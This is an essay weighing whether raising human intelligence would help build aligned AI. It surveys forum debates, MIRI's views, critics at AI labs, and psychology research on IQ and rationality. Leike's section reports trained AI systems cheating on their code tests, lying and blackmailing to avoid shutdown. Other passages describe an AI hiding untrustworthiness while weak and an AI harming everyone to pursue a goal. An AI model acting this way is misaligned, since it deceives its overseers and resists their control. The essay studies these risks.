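# Would raising human intelligence make aligned AI more likely?

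## What is the claim, and what has to be true for it to hold?

Intelligence amplification, often called "enhancement", means using biology or technology to raise human cognitive ability. Proposed methods include drugs, brain surgery, embryo selection (parents using in vitro fertilisation choose among their embryos based partly on genes) and, most radically, running a copy of a human brain as software.

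Some researchers who worry about AI think that building a very capable AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest may be too hard for the people now attempting it. They think the surest way to get such an AI is to produce more intelligent humans first, who would notice more of their own mistakes. Other researchers expect raising human intelligence to make little difference, and some expect it to speed up the development of the AI systems they fear.

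### From Friendly AI to aligned AI

The goal has had two names. The older one, "Friendly AI", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the phrase for AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them, once those systems can plan and pursue goals in the real world. He meant their observable behaviour, whatever their design. He also ruled out any solution that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought AI might quickly improve far past the human level. He illustrated the difficulty with a scenario in which somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to work on it, which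 kills everyone. The AI has followed the request in a way the user obviously did not want.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, complained in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* that the name made people think of C-3PO, the robot from Star Wars, and sounded whimsical for a serious research programme. One commenter, who spoke with parts of the UK government about AI risk, said he could never use the phrase there without undermining his own points. Yudkowsky defended the name in the same thread, largely because he liked the main alternative even less. He thought technology enthusiasts hear "safe" as a demand for unlimited spending on tiny risks.

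Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, suggested the term "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, as a MIRI insider recalls in *When was the term AI alignment coined*. MIRI preferred "alignment" to Russell's "value alignment" to avoid implying that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* dates the term's wide adoption to 2018, when a newsletter and then a research forum used it in their names.

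Some researchers now call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its user wants. The argument about enhancement concerns Yudkowsky's broader goal, an AI that reliably acts in the interest of humanity.

### Intelligence and rationality

IQ is a score on an intelligence test, scaled to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 reaches 130, one in 260 reaches 140, and roughly one in 650,000 reaches 170. People in this debate often mention an IQ of 200. On the same curve, fewer than one person in 70 billion would reach that score, so it is better to read it as "well beyond anyone alive" than as a measurement.

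People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on quite different ones, such as mentally rotating shapes. General intelligence, or g, is the statistical factor common to performance on all these tests. An IQ score is an approximate measure of it.

Rationality differs from intelligence. Epistemic rationality is believing things in proportion to the evidence, and instrumental rationality is choosing what serves one's goals. Metacognition is monitoring and correcting one's own thinking, such as by noticing that an argument is circular or that one is more confident than is justified.

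Suppose an engineer with an IQ of 140 has put his savings into one company's shares, and the price halves. He spends three evenings building an excellent spreadsheet to explain why the market is wrong. He reads the two analysts who agree with him and finds real flaws in the reports of the eight who don't. A less able man could not have built the spreadsheet, and might have sold. But the engineer never asks himself whether he would buy the shares today if he didn't already own them. He could answer that in a minute, but he isn't inclined to ask. Psychologists call such inclinations thinking dispositions and distinguish them from ability, though people with high IQs also tend to do better on many tests of rational thinking.

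### Where the question came from

The debate developed on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk, where AI was at first one danger among several. Roko (2009), in *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation*, proposed enhancement as a defence against existential risks generally, meaning those that threaten human extinction or something about as final. He argued, mostly on political grounds, that seeing the best way to avert a disaster often takes cool, abstract reasoning, but slogans are more persuasive in public debate. His example was American support for corn ethanol. He thought the policy would have ended at once if the average voter could follow a simple calculation of how inefficiently corn converts sunlight into stored energy.

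He also suspected that the benefits might come in jumps. Charities working in Africa can differ by a factor of 1,000 in how much suffering they relieve per dollar, and most donors have never compared them this way. If the average IQ of donors rose from 100 to 140, and that was enough to make such comparisons easy to grasp, their money would move to the best charities and might do a thousand times as much good.

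Several readers were unconvinced. One thought that most people can follow a clear argument but never look for one, so extra IQ would not help much. Another pointed out that more intelligence would also make people better at dangerous research, including AI research, but still guessed that enhancement would lower the risk on balance.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and a regular on the forum, brought the argument to bear on AI. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* he asked which should come first, smarter people or the AI. There must be some minimum of intelligence, he reasoned, below which nobody has a serious chance of building an aligned AI. Humans seem just barely clever enough to build a superintelligent AI that is misaligned. It would be surprising if the two thresholds turned out to be the same, and since the aligned kind is surely no easier to build, its threshold probably lies higher.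 Dai also assumed that the risk of building a misaligned AI by accident follows an inverted U as the builders get smarter. (Presumably the dull can't build anything and the very brilliant see the mistake coming, so the danger sits in between.)

He therefore favoured funding cloning or embryo selection to produce more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which he put at an IQ of 180 or above. The plan included trying to delay AI until those people had grown up. If it went wrong, human values would at least be more likely to have partly shaped the future.

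A commenter objected that knowledge accumulates, so a species barely able to invent the windmill might still build the space shuttle, given enough centuries and a working scientific community. Dai answered that he was thinking of a period of at most 100 years.

Yudkowsky disagreed at the time. In a 2008 essay, which Dai quoted in the discussion, he wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans got there first, but that waiting for them could be fatal if AI proved easier than enhancement, as building a 747 may be easier than inflating a bird to that size. Dai thought this overlooked the case where misaligned AI is about as hard as enhancement and aligned AI is much harder than both. In that case, working on aligned AI would take effort away from enhancement and make a bad outcome more likely. Yudkowsky has since changed his mind. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, now want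 to stop the race to superintelligent AI and make humans smarter first.

### Muehlhauser's five considerations

In 2013 Muehlhauser went through the case point by point in a LessWrong post, *Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI*. He called it a quick sketch and warned that colleagues at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with some of it. He started from the view that the world is unstable now and will probably settle, within a couple of centuries, into one of four conditions: aligned AI, misaligned AI, extinction from some other cause, or a world government strong enough to prevent advanced AI. He saw enhancement as one of several ways to make aligned AI more likely, along with working directly on the technical problems and reforming political and scientific institutions.

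Muehlhauser first considered a more concrete version of Dai's threshold, in which only a large team of people with IQs above 200 might be able to build an aligned AI, while researchers with IQs between 130 and 170 could build a misaligned one with a few more decades, plenty of computing power and trial and error. He doubted this. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years, provided that they worked on the right questions and were not racing against the easier task of building a misaligned AI. If they still failed, he thought the likely reason would be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either keeps improving with IQ beyond about 140. He cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how people can have high IQs without being rational, and said he knew too many high-IQ people who would count it a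 success if an AI simply maximised some mathematical measure of complexity.

A commenter thought Muehlhauser had asked the wrong question. In the commenter's view, ordinary clever people might well be able to build an aligned AI, but they may get only one attempt. The commenter therefore asked how often a team that believes it has succeeded is right, and whether a team of IQ 200 would be right more often than a team of IQ 150. On this view, higher intelligence would help mainly by making teams better at catching their own errors, which is why metacognition matters so much to the argument.

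The second consideration was secrecy. If only the people working on aligned AI had the enhancement technology, they would gain on everyone else. Keeping it from others seemed "awfully hard" to Muehlhauser. He could imagine one exception, a powerful technique with a 10% chance of causing cancer, which a few devoted researchers might accept but the rest of the AI field might not.

Unless it were kept secret, a technique that worked would spread and speed up economic growth and science in general. Muehlhauser gave this third consideration the most weight, together with his worry about philosophical skill. Whether faster growth is good or bad for alignment is disputed. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a world with slower growth has the better chance, in which case widespread enhancement could do harm.

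Fourth, enhancement might make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them would see the danger of AI and respond sensibly. Muehlhauser's doubts about IQ and rationality applied here too, and he was not convinced that the effect would be large. The last consideration, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, was that smarter designers would rely more on understanding and less on computing power and accumulated knowledge. This would presumably help alignment, since a system its makers understand should be easier to make safe than one they found by trial and error. Muehlhauser agreed but doubted that the effect was big enough to change the outcome.

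So he was mildly and tentatively opposed. He said he would not be surprised if more discussion changed his mind on some of these points.

### The five links

The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, people as they are have no chance, or almost none, of building an aligned AI, so enhancement has to come first. In the weak form, enhancement would improve the odds. Dai's threshold matters only to the strong form, but both forms depend on a chain of five links.

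1. Somebody has to be able to raise intelligence enough. How much is enough depends on how hard alignment is. If the threshold is real and high, the world needs at least a few people far above today's best researchers. If alignment is hard in the ordinary way, a larger supply of people at 150 might do.

2. Higher intelligence has to bring better reasoning and better self-monitoring. The engineer with the spreadsheet is the case to worry about. And the link has to hold near the top of the range, because the people who work on alignment are mostly bright already.

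3. Better reasoning has to improve alignment work. It might not, if what holds the field back is something else, such as money or access to the most advanced systems.

4. Enhancement has to help alignment more than it speeds up capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. The same talents serve for both, and enhanced people will choose their own careers. Under Dai's post one commenter remarked that getting very smart people to work on reducing AI risk is an alignment problem in its own right. The worry is very much alive. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, who works on human intelligence amplification and had always taken its value for granted, set out to argue the matter explicitly after several people asked whether it would only produce more smart people to build misaligned AI.

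5. The smarter people have to arrive in time. An embryo selected this year will not be doing research for two decades or more, so this link depends on the method of enhancement, on how soon dangerous AI comes, and on whether anyone can delay it.

The harm depends on which condition fails. If intelligence turns out to be hard to raise, or the smarter people come too late, the world has lost some money and effort. If they come in time but most of them work on making AI more powerful, enhancement has made things worse.

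The links also trade off against each other. A bigger increase in intelligence makes it more plausible that the enhanced researchers could solve problems that current ones cannot, but it would probably take longer to achieve, and each year of delay makes the fifth link less likely to hold. A small increase might come sooner but change very little.

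## How would smarter researchers make aligned AI more likely?

Even if enhancement works and the smarter researchers arrive in time, they would still have to do something that present researchers cannot do, or cannot do as reliably. One need not specify what that is to make the broadest argument for enhancement.

tsvibt, whose full name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, gives it in three lines. Would AI be less likely to wipe out humanity if people were less intelligent? He thinks not. Does the present level of human intelligence happen to be the safest one? That would be an odd coincidence. So higher intelligence would probably lower the risk. His reasoning follows the "reversal test", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to devise for debates about enhancement. People who object to raising some quantity have to say whether they would like to lower it, and if they wouldn't, why the current value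 is the best one. tsvibt adds that his version is "not actually a proof".

His first answer is the weak part of the argument. Muehlhauser suspected that a world with slower growth has a better chance of getting an aligned AI. Someone who shares that suspicion could reply that a less intelligent humanity would build dangerous AI later, or never, and would be safer for it. That reply is unattractive, but it passes the test. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence helps alignment more than it helps AI research in general, which requires an account of what the smarter people would do.

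### Finding ideas that nobody has had

tsvibt thinks that the world is short of ideas above all. Nobody knows how to build an aligned AI. Nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone to leave AI alone for a century either, or how to make society sane enough to manage without persuasion. Good ideas are hard to find and finding them takes brainpower, so more brainpower should produce more of them.

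People who make AI more powerful need ideas too. tsvibt answers that good outcomes are harder to achieve than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon who wants the patient to recover has to know where to cut, what to do next and what care to give afterwards. It is also much easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to draw usable energy from it. He thinks that, similarly, making a powerful AI that benefits people takes far more understanding than making one that kills them. If so, extra intelligence should favour the people trying to make the beneficial kind.

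Smarter researchers can help in this way only if an aligned design exists and the missing piece is an idea rather than, say, ten years of patient experiments. They must also be able to find that idea when a much larger number of ordinary researchers could not. tsvibt also moves rather quickly from saying that a task is "harder" to saying that it "gains more from intelligence", since cleverer people do easy things faster too. If misaligned AI is already within human reach, smarter researchers could make it happen sooner. tsvibt collects such worries in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*.

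### Telling a sound solution from one that only seems sound

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on judgement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that alignment can be solved in principle, but that humans are nowhere close to solving it. They think the bigger worry is that humans are not intelligent enough to tell reliably whether they have a solution.

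Yudkowsky and Soares compare an alchemist who believes he knows how to turn lead into gold with a physicist who knows how to do it by knocking particles out of lead atoms. These very different states of knowledge ought to feel different from the inside, but the alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think modern scientists often do the same, growing attached to their theories and giving them up only after repeated, strong evidence, if at all. The two writers blame a lack of care and self-awareness rather than a law of nature. Humanity can usually survive such mistakes, since a deluded alchemist doesn't kill everyone else.

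Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that people can do better. He worked out general relativity from a few faint clues, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might begin to see their own flaws accurately and correct for them in dozens of ways, such as noticing when they were rationalising or favouring evidence for what they already believed. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident in difficult new fields. They might even succeed whenever they expected to. Because these people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, Yudkowsky and Soares would rather give the problem to them than to an AI.

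The supplement is full of "might". Yudkowsky and Soares call it very uncertain whether the plan would work, and recommend enhancement as the most promising of several options. They also imagine a large number of enhanced researchers working for years or decades, after a halt to AI development. On a companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they describe one or two steps beyond Einstein as a "modest" improvement. (Modest, presumably, by the standards of superintelligence.)

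Their hope combines two distinct abilities. The first is calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and how often that person is right. A calibrated researcher who is 70% sure of each of a hundred claims will be right about roughly seventy of them. She can be calibrated and know very little, so long as she admits that her latest design probably won't work. That would stop her from building a disastrous AI, which is very valuable, but it wouldn't give her a good one. The second ability, succeeding whenever one expects to succeed, is much more demanding, because she would have to reach near-certainty about a design and be right. Einstein's example is evidence that a person can get from a few clues to the right answer, but it doesn't establish either ability, because one success doesn't show how often he was sure and wrong.

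Judgement could matter so much because a team that seems competent can still accept more flawed designs than sound ones when few proposals are sound. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 designs for an aligned AI, of which 5% are sound, and a team accepts 90% of the sound designs and 20% of the flawed ones. It accepts 45 sound designs and 190 flawed ones, so only 19% of the designs it accepts are sound. In general, the chance that an accepted design is sound is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*f*), where *s* is the share of proposals that are sound, *a* is the fraction of sound ones the team accepts and *f* is the fraction of flawed ones it accepts.

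| What changes | Sound designs accepted | Flawed designs accepted | Chance an accepted design is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| The team accepts 2% of flawed designs instead of 20% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| The share of sound proposals doubles to 10% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| The team accepts 10% of flawed designs instead of 20% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

A tenfold improvement in judgement raises the figure from 19% to 70%, while doubling the number of good ideas raises it only to 33%. The gap reflects the different sizes of the two improvements, since halving the false acceptances helps about as much as doubling the good ideas. Better judgement would therefore help more only if intelligence improved it by a larger factor than it improved the supply of ideas, and the calculation doesn't show whether it would.

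Even a 70% chance that an accepted design is sound would be far too low for a project that could kill everyone. With these numbers, to be 99% sure of an accepted design, the team could accept only about one in every 2,000 flawed designs. A strict team would also need patience, because it would approve fewer proposals. If it accepted 2% of flawed designs, it would approve about one proposal in sixteen, while the original team approves one in four.

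Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main subject is the plan to have AI agents do this research, but they think human researchers make the same kinds of error. For example, researchers can't safely put a very powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to study something else, such as how honestly it answers test questions, and then judge how much that reveals about how it would behave if it could do serious harm.

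Researchers also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. For example, ten safety tests might each miss a dangerous AI one time in ten. If the tests fail independently, all ten will miss it only once in ten billion times, but if they rest on the same false assumption, all ten may miss it one time in ten.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves must travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. These physicists were intelligent, and they corrected the error because they could safely test the idea by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers will not always be able to do the same. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's diagnosis of the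 problem more than their proposal to make people smarter, because a smarter group of researchers who had all learned the same assumptions could still share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues look instead for better ways of training and supervising AI agents.

### Seeing the danger early and acting on it

Intelligence might also help people take a distant danger seriously while there is still time to act. tsvibt gives the example of someone who sees the first thousand cases of a new disease and an estimate of how many people each patient infects. If she has understood exponential growth intuitively since childhood, she knows at once that she should be afraid, and how soon. Everyone else waits until the hospitals fill up. tsvibt thinks that understanding makes abstract dangers concrete. People can't feel a virus pass from one person to another, but they recoil from a needle that has just been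 in an HIV patient's arm because they know it could infect them. People with enhanced intelligence might recoil from an unsafe AI in the same way.

tsvibt admits that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs. He thinks that this gets harder as the danger gets closer and clearer, and notes that people rarely step off a roof in the sincere belief that they can fly.

But people who see the danger may build AI anyway. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is still building it, though he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, according to Transformer's early 2026 report *No, alignment isn't solved*. People in his position may think that somebody less careful would build it if they stopped, and a higher IQ wouldn't necessarily change that calculation. Enhanced people might do more good by finding a way out of the race to build AI. Yudkowsky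 and Soares hope for this too, since designing treaties, policies and professional rules is difficult intellectual work.

### Designing from understanding

Engineers can often make something work without knowing why. Metallurgists produced good alloys for centuries by trying recipes and recording the results, long before anyone understood the crystal structure of metals. Developers make today's leading AI systems in a similar way. They train a network on huge amounts of data and adjust it until it behaves well, but they do not design its inner workings and cannot fully explain them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "growing" an AI, and they want enhanced researchers to find out how to design one instead.

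The case for theory is strongest for problems that must be solved on the first try, which tsvibt calls "one-shot". People who want to build a powerful AI, and don't much care what it does, can try many times, because they survive each failure and learn from it. People who want a safe one may get only one try at the version that matters, so they can't rely on trial and error and have to work out in advance what will happen. tsvibt concludes that a greater capacity for difficult ideas would help the careful builders more than the careless ones. He adds that good government is nearly as hard to reach by trial and error, because the United States can't run a hundred different constitutions for a century each and keep the best.

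Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, also thinks the field has neglected theory. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, he blamed the companies' long success with tinkering. His new non-profit, Resolution, plans to use mathematical models and small experiments to find out which methods could still work on AI systems more capable than humans. Proving that a popular method must fail would also be useful, since that might justify slowing down. But more theory wouldn't necessarily require smarter humans. Irving expects AI systems to do much of the work, because they can already propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs.

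In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky himself illustrates the limits of understanding with the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. Its engineers knew all the relevant physics, had learned from earlier probes and could test their equipment on the ground. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

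Yudkowsky tells the story to show how hard it is to get something new right on the first attempt. The story also counts against relying on theory, because researchers understand the inner workings of AI far less well than NASA understood a valve. He denies ever having thought that anyone could solve alignment by pure theory. He admires good engineers most for knowing which projects are far beyond them and refusing to attempt those. That takes judgement, so his hopes for better theory depend on people also getting better at recognising the limits of what they know.

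### Is insight what is missing?

All of this assumes that alignment is waiting for somebody to think better. Plenty of people who work on it disagree.

Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he recalls that he was getting nervous early in 2025, when companies were increasingly training AI systems by rewarding success at tasks. Some of the resulting systems cheated on tests of their own code, others lied a great deal, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. His team measures such behaviour by having one AI act out a tempting scenario with the system under study, while another AI judges how it behaved. The team wrote some extra training material aimed at the problem, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in the tests. Leike draws the lesson that simple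 interventions work very well. He also reports that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small part of his team's time. (A decision that takes five minutes can still waste a year, so the hours may not be the right measure.)

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) says he thinks researchers need ways to turn more computing power into greater honesty, better monitoring and closer attention to what users intend. He expects this to take many rounds of experiment, and does not believe that "all alignment is missing is one clever idea". If he is right, an enhanced researcher would design better experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

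Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. In a piece that Transformer quotes, he argues that researchers can fail many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any new AI system to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, since new systems need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far been only a little better than earlier ones.

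These are serious arguments from people with direct experience, but that experience is with AI systems that humans could still supervise. Leike himself writes that researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" as long as they can read and understand what their systems produce, and that the hard problem is unsolved. He hopes to address it by building an AI that is as good as humans at alignment research and more trustworthy. He reasons that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, such an AI could too, but Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the premise that humans could.

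Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, on which alignment might be as hard as developing the steam engine, the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. If researchers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, Hubinger thinks alignment is at the steam-engine level or easier, and he expects them to succeed technically. He believes the Apollo level is still very possible, and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

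How much enhancement would help depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Steam engines came from tinkering, and a few more geniuses would at best have sped up the work. Getting to the Moon took brilliant engineers, but also a government willing to pay for a huge organisation. Many very clever people have failed to solve problems like P versus NP, and extra money would probably not help. The strong case for enhancement, which holds that people as they are have almost no chance of solving alignment, applies only if alignment is this last kind of problem.

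Other researchers think the shortage is institutional. Barak says the worst news for 2026 is that governments are not preparing for AI. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, believes that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7%, because the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow AI development if they agreed to. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an essay that called for "extreme caution" and for broader measures on top of the company's own technical work.

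tsvibt has a reply to all this. Reforming institutions, improving people's values and changing public opinion are hard intellectual problems as well, so they too would benefit from more brainpower. He is probably right. But one can say the same of any problem whatever, and it doesn't follow that intelligence is the scarcest ingredient or the easiest to add. If fewer than ten people could slow the race and have not done so, they may lack a reason to trust one another more than they lack a clever plan.

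Organising review differently can also catch some of the mistakes that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on self-correction to catch. Suppose three teams review every proposal, and only designs that all three accept are built. Each team, like the one described earlier, accepts 90% of sound designs and 20% of flawed ones. If their mistakes are independent, 83% of the accepted designs are sound, a higher share than when the single team cut its false acceptances to 2%, even though nobody has become cleverer. But if all three teams accept the same flawed designs, the two extra teams add nothing, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about such shared mistakes.

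Greater intelligence also would not remove every weakness in human supervision. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five: biased judgement, disputed values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check an AI's work. Enhancement might help with attention, reasoning and expertise, but it is hard to see why a higher IQ would make people agree about values.

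### The attempt that cannot be repeated

Yudkowsky answers the experimenters that the decisive test comes only once. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties this idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People can learn from mistakes made before that point, but a bad enough mistake after it leaves nobody to learn from it.

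In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky uses another space probe to argue that planning for repairs does not remove the problem. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to accept new software after it reached Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to improve how it managed its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna towards Earth, and the engineers never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

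He also denies that safe experiments can settle the matter. Lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten. An AI too weak to overpower its makers is in the same position, and if it reasons well it will know that.

Irving remembers a milder case that involved no cunning. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind had trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horrible racist poems. He worries that a system that behaves well at human level might likewise not behave well on tasks beyond human ability. He points out that a company that trains a weak AI by mistake can try again, but a serious enough failure of alignment may be irreversible.

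Critics in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay accept that there may be a decisive attempt and ask how much people can learn before it. One of Yudkowsky's defenders collected earlier statements from the other side. In these, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected a lot of useful feedback from ordinary trial and error, and Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch the problem and fix it. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied that people would learn something, only that they would learn enough. The two sides therefore disagree about how much people would learn, and one critic complains that this can't be estimated from stories about space probes.

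Hubinger's view is somewhere between theirs. He deliberately creates small misaligned systems to study them, and he wants much more of this work. But he expects researchers will eventually have to "one-shot" alignment, meaning they will need a training method they can trust even when they can no longer check the result.

The value of enhancement depends largely on how much of what researchers learn from weak AI systems also applies to strong ones. If most of it does, ordinary researchers in a well-run laboratory can find their errors in time, and smarter colleagues would mainly save them some years. If little does, someone will have to decide whether to trust a design that nobody can safely test, and the example of the 1,000 proposals becomes realistic. A team that still accepts one in five flawed designs should not be making that decision. Whether a team with higher IQs would accept fewer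 depends on how strongly intelligence is correlated with good judgement.

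## How strongly does IQ predict rational thinking?

Psychologists have compared intelligence with judgement for decades, though in students and volunteers rather than in people who design AI. They usually measure rational thinking with short problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many immediately think of 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

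Almost any adult can do that sum, so psychologists take a wrong answer as a sign that the person didn't stop to check. The problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West recall in *What intelligence tests miss* (2014) that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 cents.

Other problems test for base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something was to begin with. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain virus, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of the people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is she to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%. The right answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones. The team that reviewed 1,000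 designs for an aligned AI would make the same mistake if it forgot how few of them were sound, and it would trust its own approval far too much.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the usual example, people read a description of a woman called Linda that makes her sound like a feminist activist. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

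The Wason selection task measures whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong. People see four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose the two cards to turn over to find out whether every card with an A has an even number on the back. Nearly everyone correctly picks the A. Many also pick the 4, but nothing on its back could disprove the rule. The other correct choice is the 7, because an A on its back would disprove the rule.

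### Ability, inclination and knowledge

According to Stanovich, success on such problems depends on three things. The first is the capacity to reason, which includes holding a problem in mind, suppressing the first answer and working out a better one. The second is the disposition to use that capacity, so that a person notices when a quick answer needs checking. The third is what psychologists call "mindware", the tools that people have to learn, such as probability, logic and the habit of considering other explanations. Some of what people learn does harm, and Stanovich and West give astrology as an example.

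The bat-and-ball problem requires little cognitive capacity and hardly any knowledge, so failing it mostly points to disposition. Failing the virus problem can instead reflect missing knowledge, since someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result can think hard for ten minutes and still answer 95%.

IQ tests mainly measure the capacity. They tell people to do their best, and they seldom include a tempting wrong answer. Stanovich therefore thinks that a person can score well on them and still reason badly in life. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for this, as he recalls in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*. If he is right, a treatment that raised only the capacity would leave the other two unchanged. For example, the engineer with the falling shares would build a better spreadsheet but still not ask whether he would buy the shares today.

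How common such people are depends on the correlation between intelligence and rationality. A correlation, written *r*, is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 when each can be calculated exactly from the other. Published estimates for intelligence and rationality range from about .20 to .70, and one researcher thinks the two abilities are the same.

### Single problems and what they have in common

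Correlations between intelligence and rational thinking are lowest for single tasks. Stanovich and West report that performance on a range of problems in probability and scientific reasoning usually correlates with intelligence at between .20 and .35. They add that a person's intelligence and rationality can therefore differ widely, even when the correlations are corrected for unreliable tests and the narrow range of ability among university students.

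They also report that several classic errors, including base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy, are almost unrelated to intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. For example, some people judge how likely it is that Linda is a bank teller, while others judge how likely it is that she is a feminist bank teller. Nobody sees both statements, so nobody gets a hint about the possible error. When researchers compare the two groups' answers, they find about as much bias among the more intelligent students as among the less intelligent. (Stanovich and West report much the same for myside bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes.) This should worry anyone who hopes that a high IQ will protect alignment researchers from error, because they won't get a hint when an AI design is flawed either.

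The most careful estimate comes from *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021), which analysed results from 331 people aged 18 to 35, recruited from Georgia Tech and the city of Atlanta. About half had been to college. Each person took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality: the Wason task, a conjunction fallacy test and two kinds of base-rate problem.

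People did worse than chance on both tasks. On the Wason task they solved an average of 0.74 of the ten problems, whereas turning two cards at random would have solved about 1.7. On the conjunction problems they got 2.3 out of seven right, compared with 3.5 for flipping a coin. They scored this low because they chose the tempting wrong answers rather than guessing.

Scores on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes, correlated with performance on the Wason task at .19, a conjunction fallacy task at .39 and a base-rate problem about stereotypes at .33. (In the base-rate problem, a person drawn at random from 996 women and four men is described in a way that fits a stereotype of men, but is still much more likely to be a woman.) These results so far agree with Stanovich and West.

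But short tests are noisy. Someone who misreads one question out of seven loses a large part of her score, and this noise makes the observed correlation weaker than the real one. In the simplest model, the observed correlation equals the real one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. The base-rate task had a reliability of only .46 and Raven's matrices had .81. The square root of .46 × .81 is .61, so the estimated real correlation is the observed .33 divided by .61, or .54.

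Burgoyne and colleagues used a fuller method to account for the noise. They estimated one factor for what the ability tests had in common and another for what the rationality tests had in common. The correlation between the two factors was also .54. They checked whether the true correlation could be 1, which would mean that the tests measured the same thing, and the data clearly ruled that out. The rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the part due to general intelligence. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may come from the similar format of the questions.

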